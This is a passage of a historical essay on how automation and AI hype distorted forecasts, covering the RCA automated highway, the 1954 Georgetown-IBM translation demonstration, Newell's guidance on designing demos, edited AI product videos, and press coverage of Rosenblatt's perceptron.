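# How past waves of automation hype distorted forecasts of machine capabilities

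## Three waves of automation hype and what it means for a forecast to be distorted

Automation hype is the public spread of expectations about machines that go beyond the evidence of the time. There were three large waves between the late 1930s and the late 1980s: one about automatic factories and highways, one about early artificial intelligence (AI), and one about programs that copied the reasoning of human specialists. In each wave, engineers showed working machines to the public, forecasters announced what machines would soon do, and many of the forecasts failed. People often cite these failures as a reason to discount present predictions about AI. Whether they are a good reason depends on how the old forecasts went wrong.

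The automatic highway is a typical case. In October 1957 the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) and the State of Nebraska demonstrated a short strip of road near Lincoln with electronic circuits under the paving. A Chevrolet with a blacked-out windshield drove straight by following the signal from a buried wire (Hicks, *Hands off the wheel*, 2021). Three months later, RCA described in its quarterly magazine a driver who pushes a button marked "Electronic Drive" and then reads or catches up on office work for several hundred miles. RCA expected all highway driving to work this way within a decade or two, according to the IEEE Spectrum articles in Infostory's *Self-Driving Cars Just Around the Corner* (2016). No such highway network existed by 1978. Cost estimates ran as high as $200,000 per lane-mile, which might have added more than 40 percent to the cost of the Interstate system, according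 to the history site Bunk.

RCA's own engineers had been more careful. In *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*, Zworykin and Flory thought automatic control was entirely feasible technically, but they called complete control "obviously something for the future". They had tested a 300-foot section (the magazine reported 400) and next wanted a test road at least two miles long. Readers of the magazine would have expected automatic control much sooner than readers of the paper.

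### The waves in order

The wave of hype about factories and highways began at the 1939 New York World's Fair. Westinghouse exhibited Elektro, a metal man that walked and spoke on cue, and General Motors built Futurama, a model landscape in which cars drove themselves. According to Roos's history of driverless cars, General Motors predicted that wires in the pavement would control highway traffic within 20 years. After the war, attention moved to factories. The consultant John Diebold gave the word "automation" its modern sense in a 1952 book, using it to mean redesigning a plant's processes, machines and sometimes products around automatic control. General Motors began using the industrial robot Unimate in 1961.

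The boldest forecasts of those years concerned the whole economy. Time magazine predicted that by 2000 machines would make every American "in effect, independently wealthy". In 1964 a committee of 35 intellectuals, activists and technologists wrote to President Johnson that computer-controlled production would make it possible to abolish poverty at home and abroad. A national commission replied in 1966: "We dissent from this view." It had surveyed the 36 largest American industries and thought 16 of them unlikely to see any automation in the next decade. Unemployment fell during the Vietnam War, and the debate stopped "almost in an instant", according to The American Interest.

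The early-AI wave began in 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian sentences, and it grew after a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College brought the field's founders together. Herbert Simon, one of those founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organization in "much less than 25 years." The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in about 1978. These were forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, meaning machines able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work an adult human can, and sometimes of much more. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such predictions to their original texts for a philanthropic funder, places the peak of the hype between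 1956 and 1973.

Accounts differ on how that wave ended. American money for machine translation dried up after a damning official report in 1966, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill advised Britain's research council against funding a general science of machine intelligence. Many accounts describe an "AI winter" at this point, a period when funding and interest fall after expectations are disappointed. But in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh finds that the field kept growing, with membership of the main American society for AI researchers rising from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. Talk of human-level machines as a medium-term prospect did dwindle, and Muehlhauser finds it among few experts after about 1973.

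The last wave, from about 1980 to 1988, centered on a more modest technology, the expert system. Such a program reaches conclusions in a narrow field by applying rules drawn from human specialists. One of them, XCON, configured computer orders for a manufacturer that boasted of large savings, and start-ups multiplied. Carmakers were buying industrial robots in the same years. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for intelligent computers. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, with self-driving military vehicles as a test case, and gave up on its flagship land vehicle at the end of 1987. Haigh covers this period in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, and places the real AI winter in this part of the story. Hardly anyone was forecasting human-level machines by this time. The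 collection of predictions Muehlhauser examined contains only three published between 1971 and 1992, and none of the three had much to do with expert systems.

### Able, reliable, widely used

The forecasts in each wave were therefore wrong about different things, and counting them together would be misleading. A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement about what machines will be able to do. In its weak form, the machine only has to do the thing once under favorable conditions, while in its strong form the machine has to do it dependably under ordinary conditions. A deployment forecast is the same kind of statement about how widely people will use, buy or rely on the machines.

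RCA's road passed the weak test in 1957. In 1960 the company invited reporters to ride in its cars on a track in Princeton, New Jersey. One reported that when the demonstrator tried to show automatic braking behind a stopped car, his car kept going and he had to brake with his foot. He said later that he had probably forgotten to flip a switch. Nobody was hurt, but the same mistake would be dangerous on a highway full of drivers reading the newspaper. Two Ohio State University engineers, Robert Fenton and Karl Olson, wrote in 1969 that vehicle automation was feasible but would still need "a tremendous amount of effort" before a satisfactory system was in operation. Wide use was a further step, and the cost per mile was enough to prevent it.

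A more recent forecast was nearly right about what AI would be able to do but wrong about how it would be used. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers no pushback from the other researchers on stage. Ten years on, radiologists work alongside software that matches or exceeds their performance, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. There are also more radiologists. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55 percent since 2016, to 400. AuntMinnie's *Hinton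 acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That defence is fair for the capability forecast, but not for the advice about training, which made sense only if hospitals were going to need fewer radiologists.

The same confusion affects current arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for roughly human-level systems. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma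 and colleagues doubt that AI will take that long, since software can spread almost instantly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months).

### When a wrong forecast is a distorted one

The simplest measure of a forecast's failure is its signed error, which is the year the event happened minus the year forecast. A positive error means the forecast was too early. Simon's ten-year forecast for chess ended in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the signed error is +30 years.

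That number doesn't explain why Simon was wrong. A forecast is distorted when publicity, incentives or selective demonstrations moved it away from what people at the time could have known. This is different from error. A forecaster can weigh all the available evidence and still miss by decades because the problem turns out harder than anyone had reason to expect, while another can be swayed by newspaper stories and get the year right by luck. Scholars in the sociology of expectations, who study how shared statements about a technology's future attract money, people and obligations in the present, have long noticed the gap between promise and result. The Expectations Network, a research group in that field, describes early hype as often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". Distortion, however, has to be judged against the evidence of the day, because nobody knew the outcomes yet.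 It can also make forecasts too late. AI researchers who had learned in the 1970s to guard against exaggeration had a reputation to protect, and a forecaster who chooses a later date for that reason is also distorting the forecast.

Dated forecasts from before and after a demonstration, meaning a staged showing to an audience that cannot freely choose the tests, can help show whether hype distorted them. Forecasts should change when a machine does something new, so a change is weak evidence of distortion unless it is larger than the demonstration could justify. Forecasts for the automatic highway are suggestive. In 1939, with only a model to show, General Motors forecast a wait of 20 years. RCA forecast ten or twenty after its Nebraska test. In 1997 a government-backed program ran vehicles down 7.6 miles of a San Diego freeway, and the Associated Press reported that a prototype highway should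 be running by 2002, as Smithsonian Magazine's *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was* notes. The waits get shorter, but different forecasters were predicting different things, and a prototype is much less ambitious than a national network.

Good's forecasts form a cleaner series because they all come from one person. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he said 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. Some of the change came from his more ambitious target. Still, his dates moved later during the most publicized decade of the early-AI wave, when publicity should have made them earlier. His forecasts were far too early, but this evidence gives little reason to think that hype distorted them.

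Warnings from the time are a second kind of evidence, because they show what people could have known. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, told a panel in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer from any that then existed. At the same event, John Pierce of Bell Labs, who disclaimed any expertise in computers, listened to the optimistic AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky and asked how long he would have to wait. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique in 1965. Muehlhauser tried to imagine what view he would have formed in those years. He might well have shared the optimism after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, but he thinks that more than 40 hours would have brought him closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits this is a guess made with hindsight,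 but it gives "could have known" a practical meaning, which is roughly what a diligent outsider would have found in a week.

Pessimists can also look better in hindsight than they should, because a warning counts only if its reasons were good at the time. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube attacked AI with an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, but Muehlhauser found the argument unconvincing. Pessimists have a stronger case in the expert-systems wave, because the warning came from within the field. At its main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a collapse in which the autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", the start-ups fold and the funding disappears. He presented this as an unlikely worst case, but most of it had happened by the end of the decade.

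The third comparison is between what people said in public and what they said privately or anonymously. The contrast between RCA's magazine and its engineers comes close to this, as does the case of Diebold, whom The American Interest describes as a sober analyst before congressional committees and "a bit of an arm-waver" in commencement speeches. Surveys allow a better comparison. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27 percent expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent only after more than 50. Famous forecasters were not typical of the field. However, the survey came five disappointing years after Minsky's statement, so some of the gap may reflect what researchers had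 learned in between.

The period also produced the Delphi study, a survey in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers in between, without meeting. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, ran a well-known one at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They wanted to avoid the influence of persuasive but unsound arguments and the reluctance of experts to abandon opinions they had voiced in public. Of about 150 people approached, 82 took part, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. Each of six panels answered four questionnaires about two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs first listed possible developments, then estimated how likely each was in successive periods. From these answers, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert thought a development had a 50% chance of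 happening. They told the panel where its opinion stood, asked dissenters for their reasons, circulated those reasons and asked for new estimates.

Opinions converged, though not always for clear reasons. The median date for the widespread use of personality-changing drugs went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 in successive rounds. Gordon and Helmer had made the wording more precise between rounds and were unsure what caused the shift. The automation panel expected automated highways to arrive twenty-first of 25 developments, after a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. In private, then, the experts were less optimistic about RCA's road than about thinking machines. When private and public forecasts agree and both prove wrong, a sincere mistake shared by the whole field is a likelier explanation than showmanship.

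The history of these forecasts raises the questions of how the distortion arose, somewhere between a staged demonstration and a promise with a date attached, and what correction it justifies now. Pushing every current date back, the obvious correction, has a poor recent record. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts how forecasters badly underestimated AI in 2021. They expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and many of them thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. Anyone who had lowered their estimate because of the hype of the 1960s would have been even further off.

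## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves out

A demonstration usually comes between a working machine and a promise of what machines will do by a given date. Most of the choices made in designing one are reasonable, because visitors have a few minutes and little background, and they learn nothing from a system that crashes. But the same choices limit what visitors can find out about how the machine handles anything its makers did not plan to show.

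### How to build a demo

The AI pioneer Allen Newell (1975), in *On the Function, Design, Execution, and Care of Demos*, set out fourteen points for colleagues who had to show their programs to visitors. He began with five functions of a demo: to support a claim that the system has some ability, to explain how the system works, to entertain, to educate the visitor in the field, and to "strut", by which he meant conveying the quality and style of the researcher's work. He thought strutting was rarely the official purpose but nearly always in the background. He also noticed that some visitors, especially executives, might get almost all their basic education in a scientific field from demos and official presentations.

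Much of the memo is about reliability. Its advice to researchers is to keep a frozen version of the demo system, retest everything after adding any "last little wrinkle", try variations on the planned sequence, and restart the program just before the visitor arrives. This is good advice, and following it means the visitor watches the machine follow a path its makers have already checked.

Newell then advised making the path look wider. A demo should not be "demo-like", meaning a canned set piece that probably conceals as much about the research as it reveals. The researcher should make many different things seem possible at any point, let the visitor operate part of the demo, and keep optional extras ready, which make it seem "much larger than the little path traced out". A casual manner helps too, since telephoning ahead to check that the machine is ready suggests that getting it to run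 is a big deal. These suggestions differ greatly in how much evidence they give the visitor. Typing in a sentence of their own makes the demo partly a test, because visitors see what the machine does away from the rehearsed path, but they learn nothing more if they merely get the impression that they could have done so.

The memo also distinguishes three kinds of fake. A pure fake looks live but is stored output from an earlier run, sometimes edited. In a recapitulation fake, the program really runs, but the researcher could have printed out beforehand everything that happens. A support fake puts a working component in a partly faked environment so that it can run. Newell did not want to ban any of them outright, because he thought the pressures to fake were often legitimate. His rule was that researchers must clearly disclose the fakery in the demo itself. He regarded most films of computer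 performances as faked, because they combined separate shots to show a single run that never took place.

His last major demand was that the demonstrator explain how the result compares with the state of the art and with the project's own earlier state, because most visitors, he wrote, "do not really know whether to be impressed or not". Without that comparison, visitors can overrate or underrate the result. A sponsor who sees the same demo every year may conclude that the project has made no progress.

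In a commercial demonstration, the presenter acts out somebody using the product in their ordinary work. Perriam (2018) explains in a thesis on the subject that Wally Smith studied presentations of business software and called them a "theatre of use". The name plays on "theatre of proof", Bruno Latour's phrase for public experiments that persuade an audience of a scientific claim, such as Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine trial. Smith borrowed the example of a vacuum-cleaner salesman in a customer's house. The salesman and the customer both understand that he is acting out the use of the machine, not trying to get that particular floor clean.

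RCA's rides on its Princeton test track were theatre of this kind, with reporters playing commuters. Audiences have to imagine the rest of the setting, including tired users and bad data, and they tend to imagine one in which the product works. That encourages them to go from predicting what a machine can do to predicting its deployment without noticing. Smith described a demonstration as "a presentable copy of the messy private experiment", but sometimes the experiment itself is incomplete. Catelijne Coopmans, who worked inside a medical-imaging company while studying it, saw demonstrations changed to hide the fact that some software features did not exist yet or were not good enough to show.

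### Sixty Russian sentences

The machine-translation demonstration of 7 January 1954 took place at IBM's New York headquarters, two decades before Newell's memo. Readers can check it almost line by line because one of its designers later published the rules and part of the dictionary. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins used them to reconstruct how the system worked.

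The demonstration was Léon Dostert's idea. He had been Eisenhower's interpreter, had set up simultaneous interpretation for the Nuremberg trials, and ran Georgetown University's language institute. He went to the first conference on machine translation in June 1952 as a skeptic and came away convinced. He decided that the field needed less theory and an actual experiment, "limited in scope but significant in terms of broader implications". He was an old friend of IBM's founder, Thomas Watson, whose company was just starting to develop computers for civilian use. Russian was the obvious language, since the United States had more and more Soviet publications and few people who could read them. Dostert also wanted money for further research, which Hutchins thinks was probably the more important aim.

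Paul Garvin, a linguist at the institute, wrote the translation rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them. The dictionary had 250 entries, which were whole words, stems or endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Each entry also had up to three numerical codes. The first determined which of six rules the program would apply, and the others were cues for rules operating on neighboring entries. The rules could only pick the first or second English equivalent according to a neighboring entry's code, reverse the order of two items, or copy the first translation.

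One of the sentences reporters liked best was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. An operator punched it onto a card in Latin letters. The program then looked up each word, splitting it into stem and ending where the dictionary listed the two separately. It worked through the entries from left to right.

| Russian word | English choices in the dictionary | What the rules did | Output |
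|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Copied the only translation | Magnitude |
| ugla | stem: coal / angle; ending: of / blank | A code on the ending selected "angle". The stem had no code to blank the ending, so "of" stayed and moved in front. | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Copied the only translation | is determined |
| otnoshyenyiyem | stem: relation / the relation; ending: by | A code on the ending of the next word selected "the relation", and "by" moved in front | by the relation |
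| dlyini | stem: length; ending: of | "Of" moved in front | of length |
| dugi | stem: arc; ending: of | "Of" moved in front | of arc |
| k | to / for | A code on the next stem selected "to" | to |
| radyiusu | stem: radius; ending: to / blank | A code on *k* blanked the ending, which avoided a second "to" | radius |

The English is good, but the program had no information about which words were nouns or verbs or which noun was the subject. It produced the right translation because someone who already knew the translation had assigned the right codes to neighboring words. For the verb *yavlyayetsya*, for example, the dictionary offered "appears" and "constitutes", and a code on the preceding word decided between them. "Vladimir" had the code for "appears", so the program wrote that Vladimir appears for work late in the morning. In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, which "constitutes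 an important section of chemistry", the subject is "science", but the deciding code was on "compounds" because that word was next to the verb. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". The program would have translated the verb as "appears" after "Vladimir" even when "constitutes" was correct.

In *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954*, Garvin (1967) acknowledged that where the correct choice needed a rule the program lacked, the team had put a translation that suited the test sentences into the dictionary. They gave each case ending a single English preposition, whichever seemed most frequent. He wrote that running the program on the computer "showed nothing about translation beyond what was already contained in the verbal rules". This is close to Newell's recapitulation fake, since the machine really ran but the designers could have printed the results the day before. It also partly resembles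 the support fake, because the tailored dictionary let the rules work on sentences they could not otherwise have handled.

Garvin defended the program by arguing that its rules dealt with genuine problems, choosing between translations and putting them in order, and that it could translate other sentences that met its narrow specifications once someone added the vocabulary. Hutchins accepts this only for the chemistry sentences. Most of those followed a few patterns, such as "starch is produced from potatoes", and with a bigger dictionary the program could have translated many more like them. For the dozen or so general sentences, the team had made up codes just for the demonstration.

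Reporters narrowed the selection further. The demonstration had just over 60 sentences, all with a single clause and none of them negatives or questions, and contemporary reports quoted only twelve in total. Reporters preferred the general sentences, whose quality their readers could judge. The three that IBM highlighted in its press release were about speech, geometry and international understanding. The public therefore judged the system mostly by the sentences that were least safe to generalize from.

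IBM's press release for the event, *701 Translator* (1954), describes the operator as "a girl who didn't understand a word of the language of the Soviets". Most reporters repeated this. Plumb (1954) called the Russian words "meaningless (to her)" in the New York Times article *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*. In the New York Herald Tribune article *It's all done by machine*, Ubell (1954) passed on the engineers' assurance that there was no "pint-sized bilingual Russian" inside the machine.

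The operator's ignorance of Russian was good evidence that nobody was translating during the demonstration, but somebody could still have done the important part of the work earlier. According to IBM's own account, before Sheridan programmed the rules, the linguists gave Russian sentences and written instructions to government officials in Washington who knew no Russian, and the officials produced correct translations. That result would not have led anyone to predict that the officials would be translating Soviet journals within five years.

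### The limits and the forecast in the same article

Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He added that one could not yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other. He also estimated that scientific and technical literature might need as many as a hundred rules. Ubell reported the estimate as a hundred rules for 20,000 words.

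By Ubell's figures, the vocabulary would grow 80-fold but the rules only about 17-fold. That could have been right if the first six rules had captured something general about Russian, so that each new rule handled more of the language. But the team had assigned its codes to fit about 60 sentences it had written itself, which revealed almost nothing about how many rules the next thousand sentences would need. Dostert could have learned something about this by running the program on a page of a Soviet chemistry journal and counting the failures.

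IBM disclosed the demonstration's limits in its press release, which gave the number of words and rules, explained that the machine could not think independently, and rated the event "only as a scientific sample". The release also said that the linguists first wrote the sentences and then worked out where to put the codes so that the proper English would come out. Newell later recommended handing out fact sheets because spoken presentations tend to gloss over qualifications, but IBM had already given reporters the qualifications in writing.

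According to Hutchins, every report stressed the limited nature of the experiment. A newsreel script of 15 January, *Electronic "Brain" Translates Russian to English* (1954), conceded that "of course" the machine could not translate a book. But the newspaper reports also repeated the predictions, often within a sentence or two of these caveats. Plumb gave the 250-word vocabulary and immediately reported "no foreseeable limits" on how many words the device could store. In the Christian Science Monitor, Kenny's *Robot translates nimbly* (1954) also contrasted the 250 words with a potential store of hundreds of thousands.

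Both reporters had recast the limit as one of storage, which computer engineers are good at expanding. Plumb also changed the order of work, writing that the scholars first assembled a vocabulary covering seven broad fields and then found the rules of syntax. That makes the dictionary sound like a small sample of Russian that a larger one would extend. The team had fitted the codes to the sentences, as the press release disclosed. This should have worried people, but it probably took a linguist to see why it mattered.

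Dostert himself compared the demonstration to Kitty Hawk, where the Wright brothers first flew. Jacob Ornstein, writing in Science in 1955, believed Dostert used the comparison to restrain the enthusiasm. It presented the current achievement as modest, but readers in 1954 knew what had followed Kitty Hawk, so it also implied that large-scale translation was on its way. In December 1955, Schweisheimer (1955) was still quoting Dostert's forecast of three to five years in the magazine Mechanical World. Repeating the same waiting time almost two years later pushed the target date back by almost two years, which a casual reader would not have known.

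Readers mostly had nothing to compare the Georgetown output with. *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954), in the trade magazine Chemical and Engineering News, supplied a good comparison by describing an earlier trial by James Perry, then at MIT. Perry copied each word of a Russian scientific text onto its own slip of paper and shuffled the slips. A writer translated each word without seeing its neighbors, and the translated words were then put back in the Russian order. The result was jumbled, but even scientists who knew little about the subject could make sense of it. A rough but usable translation therefore needed no rules of grammar. The Georgetown output looked so much better because it was smooth, and the designers had supplied much of that smoothness by hand.

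A system with a small vocabulary could still be developed further. By 1956 a Moscow institute had a prototype with only 952 English words, but its dictionary recorded whether each word was a noun, a verb or an adjective, so researchers could extend it to new subjects and even tried it on literature. At Georgetown, a new research group examined the coding from the 1954 demonstration for a few months and abandoned it. Garvin still called the experiment a "significant first step" in 1967, and it may have been one for his own view of translation as a series of decisions, but the program itself was not developed further.

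### Who paid, and for what

Hutchins describes funding from the Central Intelligence Agency as the immediate result of the demonstration. The money came through the National Science Foundation, about $400,000 over three years at first and nearly $1.5 million later, and made Georgetown's translation group the largest in the country. Dostert's good friendship with the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, also helped secure the funding.

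The evidence that the demonstration caused the wider boom is weaker. Hutchins also credits it with stimulating new research at MIT, the University of Washington and Birkbeck College in London, but his own chronology suggests that this claim needs qualifying. MIT had been paying Yehoshua Bar-Hillel to study the subject since 1951, Erwin Reifler was already working on it at the University of Washington, and Andrew Booth of Birkbeck had run punched-card experiments in 1948. A Defense Department official at the 1952 conference already expected his department to provide money. Reitwiesner (1958) noted that several other organizations had become interested since the 1954 announcement, but this doesn't show that the announcement caused their interest.

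Funders also had strong reasons to spend the money that were unrelated to the New York demonstration. Locke (1956), in *Translation by Machine*, attributed the interest to scientists' need to keep up with publications in several languages. Gordin, in *The forgetting and rediscovery of soviet machine translation*, describes American and Soviet investment as growing in "explicit competition". The demonstration did add to that competition. Dmitri Panov, who directed a Soviet institute of scientific information, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw the system. The survey he wrote that October persuaded the KGB to support Soviet work, and American officials could then cite the Soviet program as a reason to spend more.

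The demonstration probably won Georgetown its grant and got some other projects started sooner. The grant was roughly a tenth of the $20 million or so that the US government spent on machine translation before 1966, and the government would probably have spent much of the rest anyway. Hutchins's stronger argument is that the Defense Department, the armed services and the CIA accepted optimistic predictions "far too uncritically" and asked too few questions about the money.

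Bar-Hillel became the best-known critic. In a 1960 survey he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. In his now famous example, a child looks for a toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A human translator knows that this pen is an enclosure for children, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Neither the nearby words nor the rules of grammar settle which meaning is correct. The objection applied directly to the 1954 design, whose rules consulted only adjacent items. Bar-Hillel thought that no imaginable program could solve the problem. Current language models routinely solve it, so he was wrong about machines in general, but he correctly identified what the programs of his day lacked. He recommended that researchers aim for machines that would help human translators.

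By 1964 the agencies had become doubtful enough to set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, known as ALPAC. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive. It found no shortage of translators and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but it favored research in computational linguistics and tools for translators.

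One of ALPAC's main arguments was that people had to edit machine output heavily before anyone could use it. To show this, the committee compared eleven sentences from the 1954 program with a text from a later Georgetown system, installed in 1963 at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency. Only the later text needed editing. The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging", but it still used them as a standard. Hutchins objects that the 1954 program was a showcase designed for a small range of sentences, whereas the Euratom system had to translate whatever scientists gave it. The 1954 demonstration had raised expectations too high, and twelve years later the comparison with it made a more capable system look like a step backwards.

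Other critics replied that ALPAC had considered only the needs of American government agencies, mostly for translations from Russian, and had been shortsighted about research. Euratom kept the Georgetown system in service until the mid-1970s because scientists who wanted the gist of a Russian paper could put up with clumsy English. ALPAC was right about cost and polish, but whether a translation was useful depended on the reader, as Perry's shuffled slips had already suggested.

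### Edited demonstrations since 2023

The easiest way to check a translation machine is to ask for a different input. At a conference in Teddington, England, in 1961, a company founded by a former member of the Georgetown project showed excellent translations from the Soviet newspaper Pravda but refused every request to try other Russian texts. Hutchins concludes that the demonstration was clearly deceptive, and adds that the Georgetown group had not sanctioned it.

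Viewers of a recorded demonstration cannot even ask questions. In December 2023 Google released a six-minute video in which a person appeared to hold a spoken conversation with its new Gemini model about drawings, objects and gestures on a table. Gemini seemed to follow the live picture and answer at once. Google then told Bloomberg that it had made the video using still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In one scene a hand silently makes the gestures of rock, paper, scissors, and Gemini names the game. Google's developer blog showed that the model had actually received three still images together, with the hint that it was a game.

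By Newell's definitions this was a pure fake, the edited output of something run earlier and made to look live. The text under the video admitted that Google had reduced delays and shortened answers, and the blog post about the prompts was public. But Newell wanted the demo itself to disclose such things, and many viewers never read the text under a video. Dostert's demonstration had encouraged forecasts that were too optimistic, whereas a viewer who dismissed the ability shown in Google's video because of the editing would have been too pessimistic. By 2025 the Gemini app could hold a spoken conversation about live video from a phone's camera.

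Selection is harder to detect than editing. In early 2024 OpenAI promoted its video generator Sora with *Air Head*, a short film by the Toronto group shy kids about a man with a balloon for a head. The filmmakers told the trade publication fxguide that they had generated roughly 300 times as much footage as they used and had repaired some shots by hand. The film was clearly not a live run, so it belongs with the edited movies that Newell worried about. Film crews discard good footage as well as bad, so the 300 to 1 ratio is not a failure rate. But until the interview, viewers could not know how much footage the filmmakers had discarded or how much of it had been unusable.

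## How press reports turned demonstrations into predictions

In 1954 reporters printed the translation machine's limits next to the hopes for it, which were mostly Dostert's own. It is less clear who made the predictions about a learning machine that the US Navy presented in July 1958, or about a robot that Life magazine profiled in November 1970. In both cases the scientists had some reason to blame the press for the exaggeration, and did.

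### The Navy's electronic embryo

Frank Rosenblatt was a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, which got most of its money from military contracts. From July 1957 the Office of Naval Research paid for his work on the perceptron, an early neural network that he meant as a simplified model of how a brain learns to recognize what it sees. A grid of sensors registers points of light and dark. The sensors feed a layer of "association units", which send signals to a response unit through connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The response unit adds up the weighted signals and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

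The machine learns by changing its weights. In Rosenblatt's first description, an operator forced the right answer while showing the machine examples. The version now standard, which Dobson and Mosteirin (2025), in *Perceptron*, write out as a short computer program, changes the weights only after a mistake:

new weight = old weight + step size × (right answer − machine's answer) × input

When the machine is right, the term in parentheses is zero and the weights stay the same. When it answers 0 and should have answered 1, the weights on all the active inputs go up, which makes it more likely to answer 1 next time. The opposite mistake lowers them. If some setting of the weights separates the two classes of pictures, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections; otherwise it keeps adjusting the weights indefinitely.

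On 7 July 1958, Rosenblatt and the Navy presented the idea of the perceptron to reporters at the Weather Bureau in Suitland, Maryland. Nobody had built one yet, so the bureau's IBM 704 computer simulated it. The input was a stack of punched cards, each with a square on its left or right half. The program processed about 100 squares, could distinguish left from right after 30 or 40, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials.

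This was real learning, since nobody had programmed in a rule for left and right. But position is about the easiest thing a perceptron can learn. Two squares on the left often cover some of the same sensors, and never any on the right. The machine classified squares by this overlap and could not detect shape. If Rosenblatt had scattered squares and triangles of about the same size over both halves, the machine could not have told them apart.

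The next day's New York Times article opened with an "embryo" computer that the Navy expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Dobson and Mosteirin quote a later passage in which Rosenblatt said that, in principle, one could build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious. A psychologist's remark about what was possible in principle had become the Navy's expectation. The article also said "it was predicted" that later perceptrons would recognize people, call out their names and instantly translate speech, but did not say who had predicted it. A second article in the same newspaper attributed these claims to Rosenblatt and added that he had called the step to translation difficult.

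Rosenblatt's own writings are better evidence than a reporter's paraphrase, and they show that he supplied much of the material. In his funding proposal of April 1957 he wrote that such devices were "expected ultimately to be capable of concept formation, language translation" and work on military intelligence. In 1959 he described the perceptron in print as the first machine "capable of having original ideas". When The New Yorker asked him what it could not do, he named love, hope, despair and "human nature, in short". The prediction about translation was certainly his, but walking appears in none of these statements, so it probably came from the Navy or the newspaper.

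The predictions about faces and translation had no dates, so by the strict definition they were not capability forecasts, and nobody can calculate a signed error for them. Neural networks descended from the perceptron do now recognize faces and translate speech, but a reader in 1958 would hardly have expected this to take half a century. One reason was the word "embryo", which implied that the machine would mature on a fairly reliable schedule without further inventions. Dostert's comparison with Kitty Hawk had encouraged the same assumption.

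The Christian Science Monitor clearly described the cards and the score, but then said the machine could identify things "without any human training or control". People had in fact chosen the two categories and supplied the right answers. The Daily Boston Globe reported that the Navy was well on the way to building a robot that could think. A Tulsa newspaper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks".

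That headline still annoyed Rosenblatt three years later. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961), he compared the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and listed its coverage among three reasons other scientists had reacted badly to his program. The other two were the lack of mathematical rigor in his early reports, which he admitted, and a misunderstanding of his purpose. He now insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model" and not an invention for recognizing patterns. This is hard to reconcile with the 1957 proposal, which had offered the Navy's contractor a practical device. Dobson and Mosteirin think he drew the distinction defensively, after the criticism had started.

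Despite the coverage of 1958, the laboratory held another press demonstration on 23 June 1960, this time of a physical machine, the Mark I. SNAC's archive catalog entry, *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*, lists short reports for the occasion by Rosenblatt and by Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the project's funding at the Office of Naval Research. Yovits later defended seeking publicity, saying that a government office has to tell the public what it is doing and that publicity for good work leads to more support. His office had a good reason to want attention in the summer of 1958, because it was spending $40,000 on the perceptron that year and planned to spend $100,000 the next.

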